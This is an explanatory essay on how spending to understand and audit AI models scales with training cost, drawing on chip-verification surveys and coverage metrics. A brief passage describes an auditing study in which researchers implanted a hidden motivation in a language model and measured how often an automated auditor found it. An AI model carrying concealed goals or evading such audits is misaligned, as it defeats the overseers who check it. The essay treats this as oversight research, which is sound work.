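# How the Cost of Understanding an AI Model Should Scale with the Model

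## The quantities being compared

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure tunes these numbers on trillions of words of text until the network predicts text well. Developers can then test what the model does, but the weights are not labeled by function, and a good test score does not show how the model reached its answers or what it would do in situations the tests did not cover. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, using its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text. An audit is a bounded investigation of whether a particular model has dangerous or unwanted properties.

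Training a model and understanding it both take computing time and skilled labor. A laboratory that has just spent, say, $100 million on training must therefore decide whether to spend another $1 million, $10 million or $100 million on understanding the model, and whether that share should rise or fall when the next model costs ten times as much. There is no accepted answer, but the question bears on a policy that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal, under which laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each laboratory would promise to stay below a given limit until it met that limit's standard for understanding and monitoring what its models do. A laboratory that could not afford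 to meet the standard would have to stop at the limit.

### What a model costs to build

The narrowest measure of building cost is the compute of the final training run, counted in operations (single multiplications or additions). A rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. When the model reads one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, hence 4 more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, likewise multiplies the forward pass by three.

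Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists it at 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only that part. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. The same list puts it at 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Qwen3-8B, although an auditor would have fifty times as many parameters to account for.

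Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the text, one by a reference model, and then the usual 6 operations, for a total of 10 per parameter per token. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations, including this stage, according to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

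The final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on developing a model. Research compute also covers trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas that failed and models that were never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had to disclose their finances when they went public. The final run's share of computing operations is probably somewhat larger than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

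Staff time is another measure, and the natural one for audits that consist mostly of people thinking. The research group Epoch AI puts MiniMax's costs for the first nine months of 2025 at $48 million for staff and $142 million for research compute. Z.ai's costs for the first half of that year were $72 million for staff and $183 million for research compute.

Suppose MiniMax had paid $1 million for an audit. Denain and Wu estimate that its final runs cost about $32 million, so the audit would equal 3% of that cost, but only 0.7% of spending on research compute and about 2% of the nine-month payroll. The spread is wider at OpenAI, where an audit costing 10% as much as the 2024 final runs would have cost 1% as much as that year's research compute. Someone could therefore make the same audit look serious or negligible by choosing which accurate percentage to quote.

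### What counts as oversight

Oversight cost is the compute and labor used to understand and check a model, rather than to make it more capable. The oversight ratio is the oversight cost divided by a stated building cost, which may be the final training run, all research compute, or staff. A ratio with no stated denominator is close to useless, as the MiniMax example shows.

The numerator is also hard to define. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with details such as the user, the model and the data, and that someone then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. "Everything else" is much wider than oversight, since it includes serving customers. "Safety work" is yet another category. Anthropic estimated that it used about 6% of research compute during a week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes'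 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A count of compute and labor can also miss a loss in model quality. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in layer of readable concepts. The layer makes them worse at predicting text, but by no more than a fixed amount as training compute grows.

### Four things called understanding

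People use the word "understanding" for at least four different achievements, and the prices are far apart.

Explaining one output takes the least work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild from must contain much of the activation's information. They applied the pair to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the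 difference between them. The model began to rhyme on "mouse" and "house", but the steering worked only about half the time, so the explanation was partial even for one planned word in one couplet.

Finding one kind of fault is a different job because the investigator has to search. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to malformed training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The work was surely both oversight and product improvement. Searches can also fail. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes a test in which an automated auditor had to uncover a motivation that researchers had deliberately trained into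 a model. With the new tool, and without the training data that had implanted the motivation, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool it succeeded less than 3% of the time. If attempts were independent, even an auditor with the tool would need an average of seven or eight audits for each success, so finding a fault would cost seven or eight times as much as running one audit. A real auditor also has no known answer to check findings against, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed a fault.

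Explaining most of a model's behavior requires something like a map of everything the model represents. The main tool for making one in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations in a more readable form. An activation is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap, so a single number rarely represents a single concept. The autoencoder has a dictionary with far more entries than the activation has numbers. Its first half turns the activation into a list of strengths, one per entry, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each active entry's stored pattern by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training penalizes poor reconstruction and the use of many entries at once, which pushes the network to use only a few entries for any given piece of text. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally matches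 one concept that the model uses. Researchers don't specify these concepts in advance, but work out each feature's meaning afterwards from the passages where it becomes active. For example, Google DeepMind found a feature that responds to idioms.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) maps every layer of two small Google models, of roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. The map required more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. *Gemma Scope* reports that this took about 15% as much compute as training the larger model, or over 20% as much as training GPT-3. The figure for the larger model's training excludes the compute used to generate some of its training targets. The map lists the models' parts, but most of the work of explaining how they combine remains to be done.

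Proving a bound on behavior means showing that a model will never do a certain thing, or will do it no more often than a stated rate, over all inputs in a stated class. Testing cannot prove that a model never does something when there are too many inputs to try. With the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A proof has to cover all of them together, using the model's weights. The work this takes depends on how tight the bound is, and a loose bound may be easy to prove but useless to a regulator.

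### Costs paid once and costs paid repeatedly

A total also doesn't show how often each part recurs. Inventing a method is a one-time cost, and the method can be reused on every later model. Other costs recur for each family of related models, each new version, or each use of the tool.

Whether one analysis can serve a whole model family or must be repeated for each version depends partly on how much accuracy the auditor demands. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they applied the same autoencoders to the assistant version of the 9-billion-parameter model, the results were almost as good as those from autoencoders trained on the assistant itself, when measured by how much the model's predictions suffered. The match was looser on a stricter measure of reconstruction.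 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between versions, but acknowledge that they did not study it carefully. For the successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, Google trained separate autoencoders for the base and assistant forms of each of five model sizes.

The cost of using a method can far exceed its other costs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their describing and rebuilding pair for Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, in a modest 576 chip-hours (a day and a half on 16 H100 chips), on top of a preparatory stage. The describer is as large as the model under study and writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so reading the activation at one token takes roughly 500 times the compute the model spent on that token. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. This cost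 grows with the amount of text somebody wants to inspect, which for a widely used model has little to do with the size of the training run.

### How the ratio moves with scale

The simplest way to describe growth is a power law. If C is the building cost and a and b are constants, then

oversight cost = a × Cᵇ

oversight ratio = a × Cᵇ⁻¹

The power b is the scaling exponent. When b is above 1, the oversight cost grows faster than the building cost, so the ratio rises as models get larger. When b equals 1, the ratio stays constant. When b is below 1, the ratio falls, although the oversight cost still rises as long as b is positive. For example, if the building cost grows a hundredfold and b is 0.5, the oversight cost grows tenfold and the ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value. If b is 1.5, the same growth in building cost raises the oversight cost a thousandfold and the ratio tenfold.

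The constant a scales the cost of understanding at every model size, and better tools usually lower it. This helps less if b is high. At b = 1.5, a fourfold increase in building cost doubles the cost of understanding relative to building, which cancels the benefit of halving a. Lowering b helps more, and *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides an example. It includes tools that span many layers of a model at once. The compute for these would ordinarily grow with the square of the number of layers, but a technique for skipping inactive entries made the growth roughly linear.

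The exponent also depends on how developers scale their models. One example is a tool whose cost is proportional to the number of parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best model size for each compute budget, and in its estimates parameters and tokens grow together. In one set of estimates, parameters increase a hundredfold, from 10 billion to 1 trillion, while compute increases about twelve-thousandfold, so the tool has an exponent of about 0.5. The Qwen3 models in the *ÜberWeb* list were all trained on 36 trillion tokens, so compute increases in proportion to parameters and the same tool has an exponent of 1.

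Both figures assume that the tool provides the same degree of understanding at every size, which is the hardest part to establish. Larger dictionaries pick up features that smaller ones miss, and Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on how to measure the quality of an autoencoder. A laboratory that accepts a less complete explanation of each larger model, without saying so, will record a low exponent. Estimating b properly would require a long series of products that grew enormously, with records of the checking effort and the faults that got through, and AI has no such series yet.

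Chip design comes closer. A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Designers turn the specification into code that describes the circuit, and software translates that code into gates and wires. Meanwhile, verification engineers look for places where the design departs from the specification by simulating it on many inputs and proving some properties outright. This checking before manufacture is called functional verification. When the team judges the design ready, it "tapes out", which means it sends the finished layout to the factory. If the first chips come back with a fault the team cannot work around, it has to correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing, called a respin.

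The comparison is useful because the chip industry has surveyed its own verification effort for nearly two decades, while its products grew enormously, and because that effort is large, taking roughly half of project time according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Chip teams also find out whether they checked enough once the chips are manufactured. Unlike the auditor of a language model, however, they have a written specification to check against.

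## Surveys of chip projects: how much effort verification takes

Most of the numbers on verification effort come from a single series of surveys. A firm run by Ron Collett conducted the first two, in 2002 and 2004. The series then lapsed until 2007, when the design-software company Mentor Graphics commissioned a new study from Far West Research, according to Siemens' *Prologue*. Wilson Research Group has run the survey since 2010, usually every two years. Mentor is now Siemens EDA, and its chief scientist for verification, Harry Foster, has written up most of the results.

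The surveys cover custom chips (labeled IC/ASIC), whose circuits are fixed at manufacture, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure even after the product ships. Custom chips are the more useful comparison because a fault in one can force a respin.

The 2016 survey drew its respondents from eight lists covering all regions and market segments, according to Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*. Foster left out his own company's customer list, and Wilson Research Group ran the survey so that respondents would not know who sponsored it. Removing inconsistent or random answers left 1,738 respondents. In other years, the number of respondents ranged from a few hundred to 1,886 (in 2014). The 2024 survey had 597 respondents and the 2026 survey had 604, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs.

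The stated margin of error in 2016, 2.36 percentage points, covers chance variation between samples but not any mismatch between the lists and the industry. The averages also give a sensor chip the same weight as a processor that sells in the hundreds of millions.

A change in recruitment makes the recent results harder to interpret. Until 2022 respondents came from industry lists, including the membership of Verification Academy, a training site that Siemens created. Since 2024 a commercial sample provider has recruited them and screened them for relevant experience. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, results since the switch can't be compared directly with those from earlier years, although the wording of the recurring questions did not change. The switch also seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems.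 Siemens has not described the change consistently, since Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still refers to a sample built from industry lists. It is safest to treat 2007 to 2022 and 2024 to 2026 as two separate series.

### The "70 percent" claim

Foster found no credible source for the popular industry claim that verification takes 70% of a project's effort. He had reviewed papers for several conferences, and he complained in Siemens' *Part 4* that every verification paper seemed to open with the claim. In Siemens' *Part 5* (2013), he argued that asking engineers directly would not be a reliable check, because they had heard the figure so often that they would repeat it. The surveys therefore use several narrower questions to assess effort. Even with those answers, Foster declined in Siemens' *Part 5* (2011) to endorse 70% or offer his own number.

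Verification of custom chips took an average of 49% of project time in 2007, 56% in both 2010 and 2012, 53% in 2018, 56% in 2020 and roughly half in 2026. In Siemens' *Part 8* (2019), Foster called the stability of this share remarkable given how much designs had grown. The figures are not precise to the percentage point, since Foster's 2016 paper puts the 2007 average at 46%.

Verification takes under 20% of project time on some chips and over 80% on others. According to Siemens' *Part 8* (2021), the low figures generally come from teams that assemble a chip from existing, already verified blocks, and the high ones often come from teams that design most of the blocks themselves. A language model trained from scratch has no parts that anyone checked in an earlier product. If chips are a guide at all, the better guide may therefore be projects with mostly new blocks, which spend more than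 the average share of their time on verification.

### From project time to labor

Project time doesn't measure how many people are working. The surveys also ask for the peak number of engineers on a project, which has changed more since 2007. Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, reports that demand for design engineers had grown 2.7% a year since 2007, while demand for verification engineers had grown 6.2%. By 2022 the average project had about one verification engineer for each design engineer. In some segments, such as processors, five verification engineers for each design engineer was not unusual.

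Design engineers do a good deal of checking too. They try out parts of their own code, test whole blocks and help to fix problems that the verification team has found. In 2022 they spent 49% of their time on verification. Per pair of engineers, then, the verification engineer contributes 1 unit of checking and the designer 0.49, out of 2 units of labor:

(1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745

So about 74% of engineering labor went to verification, although verification took only about half of project time. Both figures can be right because the first measures person-hours, the second measures the schedule, and verification teams are large. These projects spent almost three hours on verification for each hour of design. With five verification engineers per designer, verification's share of labor would be over 90%, if processor designers divide their time as other designers do.

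The same calculation works for earlier surveys. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives the headcounts up to 2020, and Foster's publications also give designers' time. The 2022 headcounts below come from applying the growth rates to the 2007 figures.

| Year | Project time in verification | Design engineers at peak | Verification engineers at peak | Designers' time spent verifying | Verification share of labor |
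|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 49% | 7.8 | 4.8 | 46% | 67% |
| 2010 | 56% | 8.1 | 7.6 | 51% | 75% |
| 2012 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 53% | 76% |
| 2016 | 55% | 10.5 | 11.6 | 47% | 75% |
| 2018 | 53% | 10.5 | 11.0 | 46% | 74% |
| 2020 | 56% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 47% | 75% |
| 2022 | – | about 12 | about 12 | 49% | about 74% |

(The table omits 2014, for which Foster's publications give two conflicting figures for designers' time.)

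Verification's share of labor jumped between 2007 and 2010, then barely changed for twelve years. Part of the jump may be an artifact, since a different firm ran the 2007 survey. Foster thinks the industry hired verification engineers rapidly between 2007 and 2014 because it had underestimated how much verification its projects needed. The ratio of verification engineers to designers stopped rising once it reached about one to one.

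The sum is close to the 70% that Foster could not find a source for, but it doesn't confirm that figure. It uses peak headcounts, and a project may keep its designers and its verification engineers at full strength for different lengths of time. It also leaves out everyone else on the project, such as the people who write the chip's software. The same survey answers would be compatible with a share of 65% or 80%.

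The chip-design figure is a share of staff time, so for AI companies it applies to spending on staff, not to total spending. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff accounted for a quarter or slightly more of combined spending on staff and research compute. If three-quarters of staff time went to checking, as in chip design, that work would account for about a fifth of the combined total, not counting compute for the checks. That would still be a very large share by the standards of AI laboratories.

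### How staffing grows with the size of the chip

The growth rates allow a rough estimate of a labor exponent. The simplest version sets growth in verification engineers against growth in the number of gates, the small logic elements that make up a circuit. Foster wrote in Siemens' *Part 1* that the average gate count in the surveys had essentially followed Moore's law between 2002 and 2012. He gave no percentage, but Moore's law usually means a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year. With verification staff growing 6.2% a year,

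b ≈ ln(1.062) / ln(1.414) ≈ 0.060 / 0.347 ≈ 0.17

At that exponent, a chip with a hundred times as many gates would need only 2.2 times as many verification engineers.

The figure for growth in gates stops at 2012, while the figure for growth in staff runs to 2022, and chips may well have grown more slowly in the later years. In 2010, according to Siemens' *Part 1* (2011), 30% of custom designs had more than 20 million gates. By 2020, 36% had more than 80 million. The cutoff for the largest 30% therefore rose at least fourfold in ten years, or at least 15% a year. Verification staff grew about 4% a year over the same decade, so this comparison gives an exponent of at most 0.29.

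Even that depends on which chips one follows. Projects for small sensor chips multiplied during the decade, and in 2020 a third of custom designs still had fewer than 1 million gates. A cleaner test is to compare small and large projects in the same year. Foster's 2020 slides have the numbers:

| Design size | Design engineers | Verification engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million gates | 5.1 | 4.7 |
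| 1 million to 80 million | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Over 80 million | 16.3 | 17.6 |

The largest designs, those over 80 million gates, had 3.7 times as many verification engineers as the smallest. Each of the largest designs was at least 80 times the size of any design in the smallest group, and 80^0.3 is about 3.7, so between these groups the number of engineers grew as design size to a power of at most about 0.3. The exponent is probably well below that, because many of the large designs were far over 80 million gates. In the 2016 survey, almost two-thirds of the designs over 80 million gates were over 500 million.

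These estimates all suggest that checking labor grows much more slowly than the chip. The oversight ratio need not fall just as fast, because gates measure the product rather than the effort of building it, and design labor also grew slowly. When checking labor is measured against design hours instead of gates, the exponent from 2010 to 2022 is about 1, since both kinds of labor grew by roughly half. If the series starts in 2007, the exponent is about 2, but most of the difference comes from the jump that coincides with the change of survey firm. Across the 2020 size groups, verification headcount rises slightly faster than design headcount, with an exponent of about 1.1.

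So the same surveys support an exponent of about 0.2 or one of about 1, depending on the denominator.

The figure of about 1 deserves more weight for questions of cost, because it compares labor with labor. Gate count is closer to a model's parameter count, because it measures how much there is to check. Chip designers could add gates without adding many people because they reused blocks and automated much of the work, as Foster noted in 2013. A large processor may also contain many copies of one block, which the team can verify once. Nobody has shown that the parts of a language model repeat in a way that would reduce the work similarly.

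Headcounts also exclude equipment. In 2020, 47% of projects with over 80 million gates used emulation, compared with 12% of projects under 1 million gates. Emulation runs the design on special hardware, much faster than ordinary simulation software can. Formal property checking, which proves that a design always obeys a stated rule, was used in 26% of the smallest projects and 55% of the largest. Large projects add equipment as well as people, but the surveys do not include what the equipment cost. If spending on equipment grew faster than staffing, an exponent for labor and compute together would be higher than one for labor alone.

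### What the effort bought

A low exponent is encouraging only if checking works as well on large chips as on small ones. For a long time, the surveys suggested that it roughly did. Siemens' *Part 12* puts first-silicon success at about 30% over the two decades before 2022. Most projects needed a respin throughout that period, but their share did not increase much as chips got larger.

The rate of first-silicon success has since fallen. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives 5% for 2026, which would be about 16 of the 320 respondents on custom chips if all of them answered the question.

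The change in recruitment between 2022 and 2024 may have exaggerated the drop in the success rate from 24% to 14%, but it cannot account for the whole decline. The rate also fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2022, under the old method, and by almost two-thirds between 2024 and 2026, under the new one. Both of these drops look too large to be due to chance.

Foster's preferred explanation is that the problem itself has changed, because chips now contain more processors, run more software and have to meet more safety and security requirements. According to Siemens' *Part 7*, the share of projects with at least one embedded processor rose from 52% in 2004 to 74% in 2022. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even though each block is correct and every planned check has passed, because the faults arise when hardware, software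 and power management interact under real workloads. If this is right, effort that scales with the number of blocks will fall behind, since the number of possible interactions between them grows faster. This explanation should worry auditors of language models most, because a model's dangerous behavior could likewise come from combinations of parts that look harmless separately.

The evidence for it is circumstantial, though. Foster himself says that the 2026 study does not establish that any single factor caused the decline. Logic and functional errors, the traditional target of verification, were still the leading cause of respins in 2022. First-silicon success is also an imperfect measure of whether a team did enough functional verification, because some respins had little to do with it. Flaws in the tuning of analog circuits, which handle continuous signals instead of ones and zeros,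 rose sharply in 2020 and stayed high in 2022. They contributed to respins in nearly half of designs under 1 million gates.

Inexperience is another possible explanation for the decline in first-silicon success. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own. Foster argued in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that these companies underestimate verification and bring habits from software, where a team can ship a product and patch it later. He wrote that the decline was especially pronounced among them, but gave no separate success rates for newcomers and established firms, and acknowledged that experienced firms were struggling too. To the extent that newcomers explain the decline, it provides very little evidence about how checking scales.

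The mix of respondents could matter too. The 2026 sample leans toward processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. A sample with more of them would show a lower success rate even if no type of project had got worse. But even if accelerator-class projects never succeeded the first time, and all other projects still succeeded at the 2022 average of 24%, accelerator-class projects would have to make up about four-fifths of the sample to bring the average down to 5%. A smaller shift could explain part of the decline, and so could the larger number of respondents with system-wide responsibilities, who may notice different failures.

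The decline is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain. Only the estimates of the labor exponent up to about 2020 therefore describe checking of roughly constant quality.

By contrast, the share of custom chip projects that ran behind schedule has been steady, at about two-thirds in both 2012 and 2022. Anyone who judged verification by whether projects finished on time would have seen no sign of trouble.

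FPGA projects give a rough idea of what happens when mistakes are cheaper to correct. They spent a smaller share of their time on verification than custom chip projects did, 46% against 57% in 2014 and 51% against 56% in 2020. In 2020, 83% of FPGA projects had at least one significant bug escape into production. Projects without an escape were more likely to use each of the four checking techniques that Foster compared, but only by 5 to 10 percentage points. For example, 62% measured code coverage, the share of the design's code that the tests exercise, against 52% of projects with escapes. These differences may partly reflect better-run teams doing many things well, so they are weak evidence of how many bugs an additional month of checking would prevent.

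### The sponsor's interest

Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits when chip companies believe that verification is hard and getting harder. The words "astonishing and shocking" in Flaherty's headline come from a Siemens vice president, who was speaking as the company presented new tools that use AI agents. Foster's article about inexperienced companies ends by recommending Questa One, a Siemens product. In the same article, he wrote that 60% to 70% of engineering effort "belongs in verification" and cited the study's data as support. Ten years earlier, in *Trends in functional verification*, Foster (2015) had given the 70% figure as an example of an unsubstantiated claim.

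Using an outside firm and leaving out Siemens customers protects the answers from some kinds of bias, but Siemens still controls the choice of questions and the interpretation. The staffing numbers deserve more trust than the commentary around them, partly because a flat share of labor since 2010 does little to help Siemens sell its products. The success rates are more open to bias, and there is no comparable independent series to check them against.

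### AI in chip verification

The 2026 survey was the first to include detailed questions about AI in verification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI beyond evaluations or pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimization methods, so the share using language models may be lower than 82.8%.

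The most common uses of AI were debugging, writing tests and the environments that run them, and analyzing coverage. Debugging took 41% of verification engineers' time in 2020, more than any other task, and managers find it hard to plan for because the time it takes varies so much between projects. If AI halved the time spent on debugging and changed nothing else, verification engineers would save about a fifth of their hours. The exponent would fall only if the savings were proportionally greater on larger chips, and the survey has no evidence on that.

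Participants most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results. Cost was not among them. The time saved is not yet visible in industry-wide results. In 2026, verification still took about half of project time, and only one in twenty custom chip projects succeeded with its first silicon. The results might have been worse without AI, or teams might have used the saved time to check things they had previously skipped. The survey cannot show whether either explanation is right, because it did not compare similar projects with and without the tools.

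## Coverage metrics: how much of a chip or a model has been checked

Before a chip is manufactured, verification teams assess what their hours of work have achieved by measuring coverage, which is the share of a design, or of a list of situations it must handle, that their tests have exercised. *Coverage*, an introduction for chip engineers by Allan, Chidolue and colleagues, starts from two questions. Did the team verify every feature in its plan, and were any parts of the design never run? These need different metrics because the plan and the design can each include something the other lacks.

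### What chip teams count

Code coverage shows which parts of the design never ran. Simulation software collects it automatically from the code that describes the circuit. OpenTitan, an open-source project to build a security chip, uses several versions:

- Line coverage is the share of lines of code that ran.
- Branch coverage is the share of "if" and "else" alternatives that the tests took.
- Toggle coverage is the share of signals that switched both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.
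- State-machine coverage applies to circuits that step through a fixed set of states, such as idle, fetching and waiting. It counts the states the tests reached and the transitions between them.

None of these metrics compares the design with its specification. OpenTitan's guide gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. A test that sets both inputs to 0 and then both to 1 achieves 100% code coverage. But an OR gate would give the same outputs, so the test can't show which gate the designer built.

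Functional coverage is meant to fill this gap. An engineer reads the specification and lists the situations the tests must produce, each called a "bin". The AND gate would have four bins, one for each combination of inputs. A "cross" has a bin for every combination of entries from two or more lists, such as a memory buffer being full while another part of the chip tries to write to it. People have to write these lists, and the quality of the metric depends on how well they do it.

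Assertion coverage counts how often a simulation triggers each rule that the design must always obey, for example that every request gets an answer within ten clock cycles. Teams need this count because the simulator reports an error only if the design breaks a rule, and a design can also pass because no request ever arrived.

All of these metrics measure what the tests made the chip do. Engineers still have to compare the results with the right answers, and Sprott, Marriott and Graham, in *Navigating The Functional Coverage Black Hole*, call coverage useless without a corresponding check. Fault injection tests the checks themselves. Engineers break the design on purpose, for example by replacing an AND with an OR, and rerun all the tests. If every test still passes, the checks would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. Blackmore (2020), describing practice at the chipmaker Infineon,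 counts detecting these inserted faults as part of the evidence that a project's checks are good enough.

Anthropic used fault injection when it tested an automated auditor on a language model with an implanted motivation. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, but like any fault-injection score, this rate applies only to faults that resemble the implanted ones.

### From short lists to millions of bins

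Crosses get large quickly. Ibex is a small open-source processor that OpenTitan uses in its chip. Its public *Coverage Plan* sorts instructions into 23 categories (including "no instruction") and recognizes 3 kinds of stall, in which an instruction has to wait. Instructions pass through three stages of the processor, which have 4, 3 and 3 possible states, or 36 combinations. The plan also tracks many yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an interrupt is pending or the processor is in its privileged mode.

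Suppose an engineer wanted to test every combination of these lists with six of the yes-or-no conditions, which have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The engineer also wants every category of instruction to follow every other, because one instruction can disturb the next. The cross would have

23 × 23 × 3 × 36 × 64 = 3,656,448 bins,

although the longest list has only 23 entries. If the tests reached 99% of the bins, and an engineer spent five minutes deciding what to do about each of the others, that alone would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

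Ibex's engineers do not attempt a cross like this. They shorten the instruction list by grouping instructions that the circuit handles in nearly the same way, such as addition and subtraction. They also exclude impossible combinations. All 23 instruction categories can stall on memory, but only 8 can stall while waiting for an earlier load, and only 4 can stall because the instruction itself takes several cycles. That leaves 35 of the 69 pairs of instruction category and stall type, which would cut the cross to about 1.85 million bins.

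Splitting the cross into smaller ones saves far more. One cross in the plan combines instructions, stalls and five of the conditions, and has 1,120 bins, excluding impossible pairs. Another combines instructions with the states of the three stages, and has 564 bins, excluding cases where an instruction runs in an empty stage. A third pairs instructions with the two privilege levels and adds 46 bins. The total is 1,730, or about one bin for every 2,100 in the original cross.

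There is no longer a bin for a fault that needs a particular earlier instruction, a particular state of the three stages and an interrupt all at once. Ibex's engineers can reasonably accept that risk because they know which parts of the circuit affect each other, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model.

Pruning also strongly affects how the cost of checking scales. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations but only 190 pairs, each with four combinations, so a team that tests every pair has 760 bins to fill. Doubling the number of conditions would roughly quadruple the number of bins, while the number of full combinations would grow a millionfold. A low scaling exponent for chip verification may partly reflect a decision to check only the simpler interactions.

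### What closed coverage leaves out

Coverage closure means making sure that the tests have exercised every item or that someone has given a good reason for leaving it out. OpenTitan aims for 100% on every metric it applies. Engineers can exclude code that no input could reach, and even features that are too hard to test if they judge the risk to be low. The chip designer Arm has similar rules. *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, 2020) gives Arm's target for lines, branches and toggles as 95% covered and 100% explained.

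According to OpenTitan's guide, functional tests easily reach 90% coverage, but the rest is hard. The guide describes coverage closure as perhaps the most time-consuming part of verification, "often with low return". If the designers change the code afterwards, someone has to redo and review the exclusions.

A chip can still have bugs after coverage is closed. One reason is that engineers can forget a bin, and Sprott and colleagues point out that a forgotten bin doesn't appear in the report as a gap. *Tackling Missing Bins*, by Lee, George and colleagues, describes a Samsung team that was verifying a circuit that manages cached data. The circuit tracked its data with two sets of states that had 2,048 conceivable values between them. The engineers first defined 600 bins for the values they thought could occur.

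They then wrote down their reasons for ruling out the other values and had the simulator report an error whenever an excluded value occurred. This exposed 36 missing bins and led to the discovery of seven design bugs. Many of the original bins were unnecessary because they described states that the circuit could never reach.

The method can reveal that engineers wrongly excluded a value only if a test happens to produce that value.

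Parts that passed their own checks can also fail when combined. When OpenTitan's engineers assemble a chip from verified blocks, they treat each block as a black box and measure only the signals going in and out. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the blocks' designers having made compatible assumptions about each other's blocks. Sprott and colleagues describe a phone's audio chip that has to interrupt music for an incoming call. The tests may cover muting one channel and fading in the other, yet the chip can still produce an unwanted sound if it does them in the wrong order. Verification Academy adds that different teams may own the assumptions behind such failures, and that sometimes nobody has written the assumptions down. Engineers would find it hard to write a bin for an assumption they don't know they are making.

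All this makes it hard to compare projects by whether they use coverage. Siemens acknowledged in its 2018 study that a project that let a bug escape might report using functional coverage even though its list of bins was poor. The survey could not measure the quality of the lists.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code and the behavior depends on the weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. This is the share of neurons, the network's small computing units, whose activation rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

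DeepXplore looked for inputs that activated previously unused neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including one where a driving network steered toward a guardrail when the picture got darker. The results made neuron coverage popular, but coverage only helped decide which inputs to try, while the disagreement between networks revealed the errors.

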